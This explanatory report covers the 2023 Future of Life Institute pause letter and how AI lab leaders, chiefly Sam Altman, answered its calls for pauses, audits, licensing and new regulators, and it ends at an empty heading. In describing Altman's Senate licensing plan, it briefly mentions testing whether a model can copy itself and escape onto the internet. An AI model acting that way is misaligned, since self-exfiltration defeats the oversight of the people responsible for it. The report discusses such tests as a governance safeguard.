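# How AI lab leaders answered the 2023 pause letter's calls for oversight

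## What did the pause letter ask for?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter) is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked AI labs to stop training their strongest systems for at least six months. It also asked for new regulators, independent audits and five other governance measures. A lab could refuse the pause and still support the other measures. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did roughly that when he criticised the letter and soon afterwards proposed regulation of his own.

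OpenAI had released GPT-4, the language model that FLI used as its yardstick, eight days before the letter's date. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* page ranks it first of the five models that the research group tracked at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put its score on a simulated bar exam around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4 was below the 5th percentile on the competitive programming site Codeforces and still made up facts, but FLI cited the report as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

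Very few companies could train a model stronger than GPT-4. Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute noted in its policy brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) that a model of this class needed thousands of specialised chips running for months. The brief included an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much computation as the next largest model, Google's Minerva.

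Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign it. When Kahn (2023) reported the letter in Fortune on 29 March, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. By 5 May, the number of signatories had reached 27,565.

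### The pause

FLI first asked "all AI labs" to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. FLI did not explain how anyone would verify that a lab had stopped.

The request was narrower than the letter's title suggests, because it allowed other AI research and the use of products already on the market to continue. FLI wanted the labs to focus on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

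The letter also asked for the labs to use the pause to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, and for outside experts to audit and oversee those protocols. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is much stricter than the precedent in FLI's footnote, an OECD principle that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A system with a real but tolerable risk could satisfy the OECD wording but probably not FLI's.

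The letter, its FAQ and FLI's policy brief differ on how long the pause should last. The letter called for "at least 6 months" and the FAQ for six months, but the policy brief described a pause with no end date, lasting until the labs had protocols to make their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A lab leader who rejected a six-month pause was rejecting much less than one who rejected an open-ended pause. FLI accepted that the governance work would take longer than six months, and hoped that a pause would help build the political will for it.

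FLI also argued in its FAQ that the labs probably wanted a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to keep training and releasing larger models, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. It quoted no lab saying so. The leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose public comments it cited had acknowledged risks and called for regulation, but that does not show they wanted to pause. The point about competition has held up better. In July 2026, staff at several of the same companies signed a statement that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

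No pause followed. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said he had never thought an immediate pause was likely. His main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

### What "more powerful than GPT-4" meant

Nobody can measure a model's power before training it, so FLI's FAQ proposed using the total amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, and suggested that the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. A legal cutoff based on training computation is called a compute threshold. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and training a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time) takes an enormous number of them.

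OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's training computation, size and hardware, citing competition and safety, so a rival lab that wanted to comply did not know how much computation it had to stay below. Epoch AI has since estimated GPT-4's total at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, based on the hardware and the length of training, and labels the estimate low-precision.

Governments later adopted the same kind of threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the two best-known examples, 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Crossing a threshold can trigger duties rather than a ban. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes duties that include notifying the government before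 a training run, reporting on security and sharing safety test results.

Training compute is a reasonable proxy for a model's capability at any given time, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more out of the same computation. By early 2026, Epoch AI rated Qwen2-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, level with GPT-4, though it estimates that Qwen2-72B was trained with 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventh of GPT-4's total. A pause with its threshold set at GPT-4's training compute would not have covered it. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules based on compute thresholds impose no duties for that stage.

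The alternative is a capability threshold, which is defined by what a model can do, such as help someone design a biological agent. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "more powerful", but someone has to test the model to know whether it has crossed the threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each since written capability thresholds into their safety policies, where crossing one triggers stronger security and limits on release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that the companies chose these thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, which makes them hard to compare across companies.

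### The sentence FLI took from OpenAI

FLI quoted *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's February 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI had written that it might become important "at some point" for developers to get an independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast the computation used to create new models grows. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now."

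The quotation is accurate, but the surrounding sentences matter. Just before it, OpenAI wrote that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, without the qualifier "at some point". Just after it, the company supported public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model from use, and wanted major governments to have information about training runs above a certain scale. Later, it said that coordination among developers to slow down "at critical junctures" would probably be important.

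OpenAI had already committed to a fair amount of what FLI wanted, and it repeated the commitment to independent auditing in the GPT-4 report a month later. But it had not endorsed a pause. A limit on the growth of compute would let labs keep training larger models, only more slowly, whereas FLI wanted them to stop. Elsewhere in its statement, OpenAI argued that the safest route was to release successively stronger systems and learn from their use, and that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. FLI could reasonably ask OpenAI when "at some point" would be, but the quotation did not show that OpenAI had accepted a pause.

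### The seven governance measures

The second request was a list of measures that FLI called a minimum. The letter also said that AI developers "must work with policymakers" to build AI governance faster. It describes each measure in only a phrase or so, and most of the detail comes from the policy brief.

- FLI wanted new and capable regulators that deal only with AI. In the brief it backed a design by the economist Anton Korinek, in which a national agency decides which systems to oversee, orders assessments of their effects and has the power to act on what it finds. FLI hoped that an international body would eventually coordinate these agencies.
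- Highly capable systems, and large concentrations of computing power, should be under oversight and tracking. The brief is tougher here. Governments should make access to large amounts of AI computing power conditional on a full risk assessment, and sellers of chips and cloud computing should have to know who their customers are.
- Provenance and watermarking systems would help people to tell real material from synthetic, and help developers to trace leaked models. Leaks were topical, since Meta's LLaMA model had got out onto the internet in early March 2023. A developer can embed a hidden mark in the model itself and later use it to show where a stolen copy came from.
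- Auditing and certification would become an established trade, as in other industries. Under the brief's version, accredited outside auditors would test high-risk systems for dangers such as use in weapons, and no developer could deploy one without their certificate.
- Developers would be liable for harm that AI causes. FLI proposed strict liability for the makers of general-purpose systems, which means that they would pay for damage even if nobody could show that they had been careless.
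- Governments would pay for technical research on AI safety. FLI cited an estimate that only about 100 people in the world did such work full time, and asked for at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratories to go to it.
- Well-resourced institutions would help society to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI would cause, especially to democracy. This is the vaguest of the seven. FLI did not name or describe any such institution, and none of the brief's recommendations corresponds to it.

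These measures would burden the labs to very different degrees. Public research funding places no burden on a developer and may even help it, while strict liability or government control of computing power would directly affect its business. A lab leader's general support for "regulation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measures, and which versions of them, the leader meant.

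### Audits and licences

An independent audit is a check by outside experts that a model or its developer meets stated safety standards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that auditors need deep access to information the company does not publish. They compare this to financial auditing, where outsiders examine confidential accounts and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. They want such audits so that AI companies stop "grading their own homework". FLI had hoped that a pause that might last six months would produce audited protocols good enough to remove reasonable doubt about safety. The paper's four-level scale of assurance shows how far off that goal was. The best practice of early 2026 reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

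Unlike an audit, which produces a finding, a licence is a permit that a developer needs before training or releasing certain models. The government issues it and can withdraw it. The United States regulates aviation, medicines and nuclear power in a similar way, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses all three as models for AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separates a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. The case for a development licence is that someone may steal or leak a dangerous model before its developer releases it. Such a licence could require strong security and a risk assessment before training starts.

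The pause letter does not use the word "licence". The policy brief proposes a mandatory certificate before deployment, which would work much like a deployment licence, except that accredited auditors would issue it instead of the government. The Future of Life Institute explicitly asked for deployment licences in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation*, published in September 2023. Altman had by then asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

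## What did Sam Altman object to, and what did he propose instead?

### The MIT remarks

Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that Altman gave one of his first public responses to the pause letter on 13 April 2023, three weeks after the letter's date. Lex Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher, asked him about it when he spoke by video at an MIT event on business and AI. Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023) reported that he agreed with parts of the letter but thought it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He wanted caution and more rigour about safety as models became more capable, but did not think the letter was the best way to get them.

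One of Altman's two specific complaints was that an earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He said that OpenAI was not and would not "for some time", so in that sense the letter was "sort of silly", in remarks quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. The rumour was circulating at the time. The Decoder (2023) noted that analysts at Morgan Stanley had inferred from Nvidia's chip sales in February that GPT-5 was in training. The published letter does not claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5.

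Altman's other, stronger objection was that the letter left out the "other things on top of GPT-4" that OpenAI was doing, which he said raised safety issues. The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which connect the model to the web and to other software. FLI's proposed pause did not cover work on existing models, but a developer can make a model more dangerous just by giving it new tools. A month later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, told the Senate that within weeks of the plugins' release someone had built Auto-GPT, an open-source program that let AI systems use the internet and access source code.

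### The answer to Senator Hawley

On 16 May Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would pause development for six months or longer. His reply, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record of the hearing, is a fuller objection than the one he made at MIT. (Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, a rush transcript from the same day, has it under Hawley's name by mistake.)

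Altman said that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He was not sure what labs would do after a six-month pause, or whether they would pause for another six. He thought the important things were audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and safety standards that a model has to pass before training. OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4 rather than adopt a "calendar-clock pause".

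FLI had in fact said that labs should use the pause to write shared safety protocols and let outsiders audit them. Altman's objection is stronger against the pause's fixed length, since the protocols might not be ready when it ended. FLI's policy brief addressed this by making the pause last until the protocols existed, which is quite close to Altman's idea of a standard that labs must meet before training. They still disagreed about whether labs should wait until someone had written the standard, as FLI wanted, or carry on in the meantime, as Altman wanted.

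Altman thought it was safe to continue because OpenAI saw nothing that would make training its next model dangerous in itself. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and would really "need to take a pause". So he accepted pauses in principle, but in response to evidence of a problem, which in his account the developer would find.

Altman also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. That period ran to mid-November 2023, almost two months beyond the letter's minimum pause. In June he said that OpenAI was "nowhere close" to GPT-5, according to The Decoder. On this schedule, a six-month pause would have had little effect on OpenAI, at least for its next flagship model. But OpenAI could change its plans at any time, and those plans did not bind its rivals. FLI wanted a commitment that bound every leading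 lab, regardless of what it called its next model.

A pause had little support at the hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, warned that "the world won't wait", and Senator Cory Booker pointed out that nobody could enforce a pause. Even Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He would rather stop companies from releasing systems to 100 million people without outside review.

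### The licensing plan

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman said he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw a licence and enforce safety standards. The standards would include specific tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. A model would have to pass these tests before release. Independent experts would audit whether the model met the stated thresholds.

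This went further than the letter, which does not mention licences. Hendrix recorded that Altman also agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its licence. Altman was more cautious in his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he said the government "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a crucial threshold. Registration can be much weaker than licensing, because a developer may only have to tell the government what it is doing, not get permission.

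He was also unclear about when the tests would happen. He told Hawley that a model should pass safety standards before training, and Kennedy that it should pass tests before deployment. A model can't be tested before it is trained, so a pre-training standard would have to cover something else, such as the developer's security or its forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Kennedy asked Altman to send details of the tests. When asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment, Altman described a process instead in *Questions for the Record* (2023), his written answers of 22 June. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of outputs in a risk category that a model should refuse. At other times it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. An internal safety board reviewed models likely to be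 much more capable than earlier ones. For dangerous capabilities, Altman enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, in which OpenAI described that model's risks and how it had tested for them.

Altman had asked Congress to require fixed tests when OpenAI had no fixed list itself. He was open about this, and wrote that OpenAI and other labs were still researching standard evaluations. The lack of standard tests could even be an argument for an agency to develop them. But it weakens his reply to Hawley, because he had offered standards as the alternative to a pause, and most of them did not exist yet.

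### Where the line would fall

This plan depends largely on which models would need a licence. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman to define them. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but it would have to change over time, for instance by falling as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested a model that could help create novel biological agents, or one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs".

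Altman's persuasion example is hard to reconcile with his other remarks about licensing. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Marcus cited an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If a model needs a licence once it can influence someone's beliefs, GPT-4 probably needed one already. Yet Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which might take a long time. He had asked Ossoff for time to prepare a proper answer, so the persuasion threshold was probably a slip. The biological threshold fits better with his other remarks.

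A licence for future models would also not cover the tools that OpenAI was adding to GPT-4, which Altman had criticised FLI for ignoring. For existing systems, he supported lighter measures. He wanted clear labels on generated images, and he told Blumenthal that companies should publish their test results and that independent audits of those results were "very important".

Altman wanted to require licences only for the most capable models because of the harm regulation could do. He told Senator Peter Welch that a badly designed agency could slow American companies down and let China get ahead, or impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

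### An international inspectorate

At the hearing, Altman had cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for global oversight of AI. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would follow, partly because of the chip supply chain and American power over the companies involved.

Six days later he developed the idea with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They defined superintelligence as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They proposed an IAEA-like body with authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers complied with safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Tracking computing power and energy use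 would make this oversight more practical. Companies could start by adopting some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them. The body would deal with existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

The founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. They suggested that governments set up a joint project that existing efforts could join, or that the developers agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". This is the closest OpenAI came to the letter's main request, since a pause is a temporary growth limit of zero. But capability has no agreed unit, and the founders did not suggest a rate. In February the company had written about limiting the growth of compute, which can be measured.

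In "Governance of superintelligence", Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever opposed a complete halt to superintelligence development. They argued that the benefits would be enormous, the cost of building it was falling each year, and more and more groups were trying. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. This is a decent argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a six-month pause, which in 2023 would have involved only the few companies able to train a model stronger than GPT-4. In the long run, it also counts against OpenAI's own proposal to limit the growth of AI capabilities, because if frontier training becomes cheap, enforcing that limit would mean watching just as many developers as enforcing a ban.

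The founders wanted companies and open-source projects to be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" below a "significant capability threshold". They compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies. The exemption from audits is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark to Blumenthal that independent audits were very important, unless he meant that audits of current models should be voluntary.

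### The letter's measures and OpenAI's

The table compares FLI's seven governance measures with what Altman and OpenAI supported between April and June 2023.

| Measure in the pause letter | Position of Altman and OpenAI | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| New regulators dedicated to AI | A US licensing agency, and eventually an IAEA-like body | Close, but only for models above a high threshold |
| Oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and computing power | Licensing or registration; OpenAI also favoured tracking compute and energy use | Close, with the same limit |
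| Provenance and watermarking | Labels on generated images, and voluntary company commitments on provenance | Partial. FLI also wanted help with tracing leaked models |
| Auditing and certification | Independent audits against stated safety thresholds | Close for the strongest models; OpenAI opposed required audits below the threshold |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | A new framework in which developers, business customers and users share responsibility | Far from the strict liability in FLI's brief |
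| Public funding for safety research | OpenAI described its own research. Altman did not ask Congress to fund more | No match |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | Altman backed efforts such as modernised unemployment insurance and help for workers whom AI affects | Partial, and mostly economic |

Altman and FLI's clearest substantive disagreement was over liability. FLI wanted developers held liable even if they had been careful. In his written answers, Altman said the law should consider what each party had done, including whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had tried to get around them. He warned that an overly restrictive framework could lead to heavy censorship of what models offer their users, and that an overly lax one would let companies profit at society's expense. When Hawley suggested simply letting people sue AI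 companies, Altman asked, "Can't people sue us?" He agreed that clearer laws would be good.

### An example: a model slightly stronger than GPT-4

Suppose that in June 2023 a lab wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The lab expects the model to write better code and make fewer factual mistakes, and has no reason to think it will be dangerous in any new way.

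Under the letter, the lab should not start the training run. If compute is the proxy for power and GPT-4 sets the threshold, the run exceeds it, even if the model would turn out to be harmless. The lab would wait until late September at the earliest and help write safety protocols in the meantime, and it could keep selling its existing model. Afterwards it could train the new model if it followed the protocols, which would have to make the system safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

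Under Altman's preferred scheme, the lab could probably go ahead. If the threshold were the ability to help create novel biological agents, the lab would expect its model to stay below it and would not apply for a licence. It could then train, test and release the model without a compulsory audit. But if the tests showed that the model could help create such agents, the lab would need a licence for a model it had already built and that someone could steal.

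A compute threshold avoids this problem because the lab knows roughly how large a training run will be before starting it. But Altman did not give a number. The later European threshold would cover both this model and GPT-4, while the American one would cover neither.

Altman's written answers of 22 June suggest a much lower threshold than the superintelligence post of 22 May, which was about systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". In the June answers, he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models that would probably outperform those already shown to be safe. If GPT-4 counts as safe, that includes the model in this example, and the trigger is nearly the same as FLI's. The lab would have to apply for a licence instead of stopping, whereas under the May post it would clearly be exempt. Altman listed the definition of these models among the open questions,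 so both readings are possible.

### Was Altman inconsistent?

The dates do not support a change of mind by Altman, though he can look inconsistent or insincere for seeming to dismiss the letter in April and then ask for most of its contents in May. OpenAI had backed independent audits in February, before the letter existed, and at MIT he said that he agreed with parts of it. He also did not think that FLI was exaggerating the danger. On 30 May, Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reported that he had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

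Altman and FLI both wanted a specialised regulator, outside audits and some tracking of computing power for the most powerful models. They disagreed mostly about when these measures should begin and what labs could do in the meantime. FLI's pause would have affected the next model that any leading lab trained. Altman's licences, at least as he described them to Hirono, would have imposed no requirements on anything OpenAI was selling, so he could support them with little immediate effect on the company. Someone who believed that the serious risks lay in future systems would draw the line in the same place, so this does not show that he was insincere.

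Altman and FLI still disagreed on some points of substance, including liability and how much proof of safety a developer should need. Altman wanted models to reach stated scores on particular tests, and he described OpenAI's own practice as a judgement that a model was "sufficiently safe". A model could meet that standard with known faults, as GPT-4 had. FLI's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt would be far harder to meet, and a lab held to it might have had to wait much longer than six months.

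## Did other lab leaders want audits and new regulators?

Several other lab leaders wanted outside testing of powerful models, but Microsoft was the only large company that clearly joined Altman in asking for a licensing agency. Google and IBM preferred to rely mainly on existing regulators, and Yann LeCun of Meta opposed any regulation of AI research. The best-known company heads who signed the pause letter did not run frontier labs.

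### The signatories

Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, signed the letter. Semafor reported that he did not agree with everything in it, but thought the speed of the AI race was "not safe for something the creators consider as potentially an existential risk". He wanted the labs to "take a breath, coordinate and carry on".

In May, Fortune's *AI controls humanity in worst-case scenario but will probably find us boring* (2023) pointed out that Stability was "racing ahead" with new products. This did not conflict with the pause, which covered only models stronger than GPT-4 and so would have stopped Stability's largest rivals without affecting its own work. Stability was best known for an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Its first language models had three and seven billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's older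 GPT-3.

Mostaque asked for much less when he wrote to the Senate subcommittee three days before Altman testified. He described the pause letter as "calling for greater caution" and did not mention a pause. In the attached proposals, Stability AI (2023) suggested reporting by cloud companies when customers use their services for very large training runs, security guidelines for developers of highly capable models, and "open or independent evaluation". It did not propose a new agency, and it warned that overbroad rules could eliminate open innovation. It listed "licensing" among the things to try before regulation, probably meaning the terms that a developer attaches to its own model.

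Elon Musk's motives are harder to judge. He co-founded OpenAI and offered to run it in 2018, then left when the other founders refused, according to Semafor. He had since criticised the company for creating a for-profit arm and taking billions of dollars from Microsoft (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). He was also founding a rival lab, xAI, which he announced in July 2023. A pause could have helped xAI catch up, although the Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for that. But Musk had warned about runaway AI for years, so he may well have meant what he signed. His signature put him behind the letter's call for audits and dedicated regulators, but it does not show what he thought of licences.

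### Microsoft's licensing plan

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, did not expect anyone to pause. "I'd rather see government move faster," he said on 12 April (Capelouto 2023, *Microsoft president*). He argued that a six-month pause would achieve nothing if regulation paused as well, but FLI had asked governments to speed up their work on regulation while the labs waited. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, went further. Business Insider reported that he told Fortune he would prefer "an acceleration of research and development" and called the pause a "very ill-defined request in some ways".

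On 25 May, nine days after Altman's testimony, Microsoft endorsed his call for licensing and a new regulator in *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper with a foreword by Smith. *Governing AI* gave more detail than Altman had given the Senate. It proposed that a developer of a "highly capable" model would notify the regulator before a large training run and assess the model for dangerous or surprising capabilities. Internal and external experts would test the model before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

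Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that train and run these models. An operator would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards and, in some cases, check who its customers were, as banks do. It might also have to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. FLI's policy brief proposed similar customer checks.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the design. It had built OpenAI a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and it sold cloud computing to other companies. A data-centre licence would have put new duties on Microsoft, but the company could have met them more easily than almost anyone else. The plan did, however, allow a model developer to build its own data centre and get it licensed.

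Microsoft thought existing law was often enough for ordinary applications of AI. For example, a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages must still obey the laws against discrimination. Microsoft wanted new laws for the most powerful models and the infrastructure behind them. Smith (2023) kept to this position in September, telling the Senate that Microsoft supported a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body.

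### Testing before licensing

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, took no side on the pause at first. A spokesperson told Kahn that it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to AI safety.

Anthropic was more definite in June, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on AI accountability. Anthropic (2023) proposed that the government fund research into safety evaluations and use the findings to set a risk threshold. Evaluations against that threshold would then be compulsory for all models. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were not good enough, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. Developers would also register large training runs in advance.

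This was a kind of pause, but it depended on test results and applied to release. A lab could still train a dangerous model and keep it, and someone could then steal it. As with Altman's plan, nobody had yet worked out where the threshold should be. Anthropic acknowledged this and made that research its first step.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release, some run by third parties and by national security experts in government. His proposal was similar to Altman's call for independent audits. It would also work much like a deployment licence if the government could block models that failed the tests.

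In an interview with the Guardian in October 2023, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested starting international oversight with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and has no power over companies. He hoped that an international centre for safety research would follow, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency that would audit AI systems. OpenAI's founders had proposed such an agency in May, but Hassabis treated it as a distant possibility.

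### Working through existing regulators

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause. He said in an interview that he liked the spirit of the letter but did not see exactly how companies could carry out a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied that this would mean little if other companies carried on. He saw no effective way to pause "without getting governments involved".

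Pichai's point about competition is a good reason for Google not to stop alone, but it is not an argument against a pause that governments enforce, which FLI had already requested if the labs could not agree on one. Although Pichai did not ask for such a pause, he thought AI was "too important an area not to regulate" and too important not to regulate well.

In its June comment to the NTIA, Google opposed a "Department of A.I.", according to the Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?*. Google instead wanted a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to advise the regulators of each sector. OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* reported that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called this a "hub-and-spoke model". He argued that AI would affect so many sectors that it needed regulators who understood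 each of them.

The argument is persuasive for a product like a diagnostic tool, which a medical regulator is well placed to judge. It is weaker for a general-purpose model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the danger exists before anyone uses the model in a particular sector. NIST could write tests for such a model, but it is not a regulator and could not require developers to pass them.

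Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, also asked Congress for regulation when she testified beside Altman at the May hearing. She proposed "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Companies would have to carry out impact assessments for high-risk uses and attest that they had done so. This is weaker than an independent audit because the company assesses itself. She was "not sure how practical" the pause would be.

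Montgomery's view of a new agency shifted during the hearing. In the transcript by Hendrix, Senator Graham asked whether the United States should have one, and she answered, "I don't think so." She thought that some AI tools might "potentially" need a licence. Later she told Senator Coons that waiting for a new agency could delay action on present harms, and that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. Senator Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble agency to monitor AI, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." IBM's position was perhaps closer to using existing regulators first than to opposing any new agency.

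Senator Hirono raised a more basic problem with regulating AI by use, which is that a developer cannot assign a model to one risk category in advance when the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud.

### Yann LeCun's opposition

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the pause letter and said he disagreed with its premise. He thought current systems were far from the kind of intelligence that could threaten humanity. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. He objected less to rules for products that use AI.

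This puts him at odds with FLI and also with Altman, since a licence to train a model regulates development, however high the threshold. Meta also had a stake in the question, because it released its Llama language models for others to download and modify.

### Why they signed the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside reducing risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Meyer, the signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott. None of them had prominently supported the pause letter two months earlier.

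The simplest explanation is that the statement did not ask them to do anything. Altman had objected mainly to the pause, and the new text did not include one. Meyer reported that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, thought a longer text could obscure the main message and give people small details to object to. Hendrycks hoped the statement would lead to more thought about policy.

Meyer was more suspicious, and thought the lack of detail appealed to the lab leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. He may be right, but that does not show that they were insincere about the risk. Someone can believe that AI might cause extinction and still think a six-month pause is a poor remedy. The signatures are good evidence of what these leaders were willing to say about the danger, but are almost no help in judging their views on audits or licences.

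No one from Meta signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, which is consistent with the public skepticism about that risk from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. But a missing signature is weak evidence of a person's views, since Elon Musk did not sign either, although he had been warning about AI for years.

### The fear of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when firms control the regulator meant to oversee them, or shape its rules to suit themselves. This worry arose as soon as the pause letter came out. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected the letter would "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate", as Kahn reported. When Microsoft backed licensing in May, Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) noted the same fear about Microsoft's plan.

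Gary Marcus and Senator Hawley both raised regulatory capture at the May hearing. Marcus feared rules so burdensome that "only the big players" could follow them, while nothing much improved. He still wanted a cabinet-level AI agency, and offered this as a danger to avoid when designing one. Hawley worried about the agency itself, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit could take a decade or more. Hawley cannot have thought the risk of capture ruled out a regulator, since by September he and Blumenthal were proposing an oversight body with licensing powers.

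In a post on X at the end of October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to capture the regulation of the AI industry. He feared that their warnings would lead governments to restrict open-source AI and leave a few companies in control of the technology.

Claims about motives are difficult to test, because a company could ask for a licensing agency either out of sincere fear of its own technology or to burden its competitors. LeCun's employer also had a commercial interest. The effects of the proposed rules are easier to examine.

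### Do high thresholds solve the problem?

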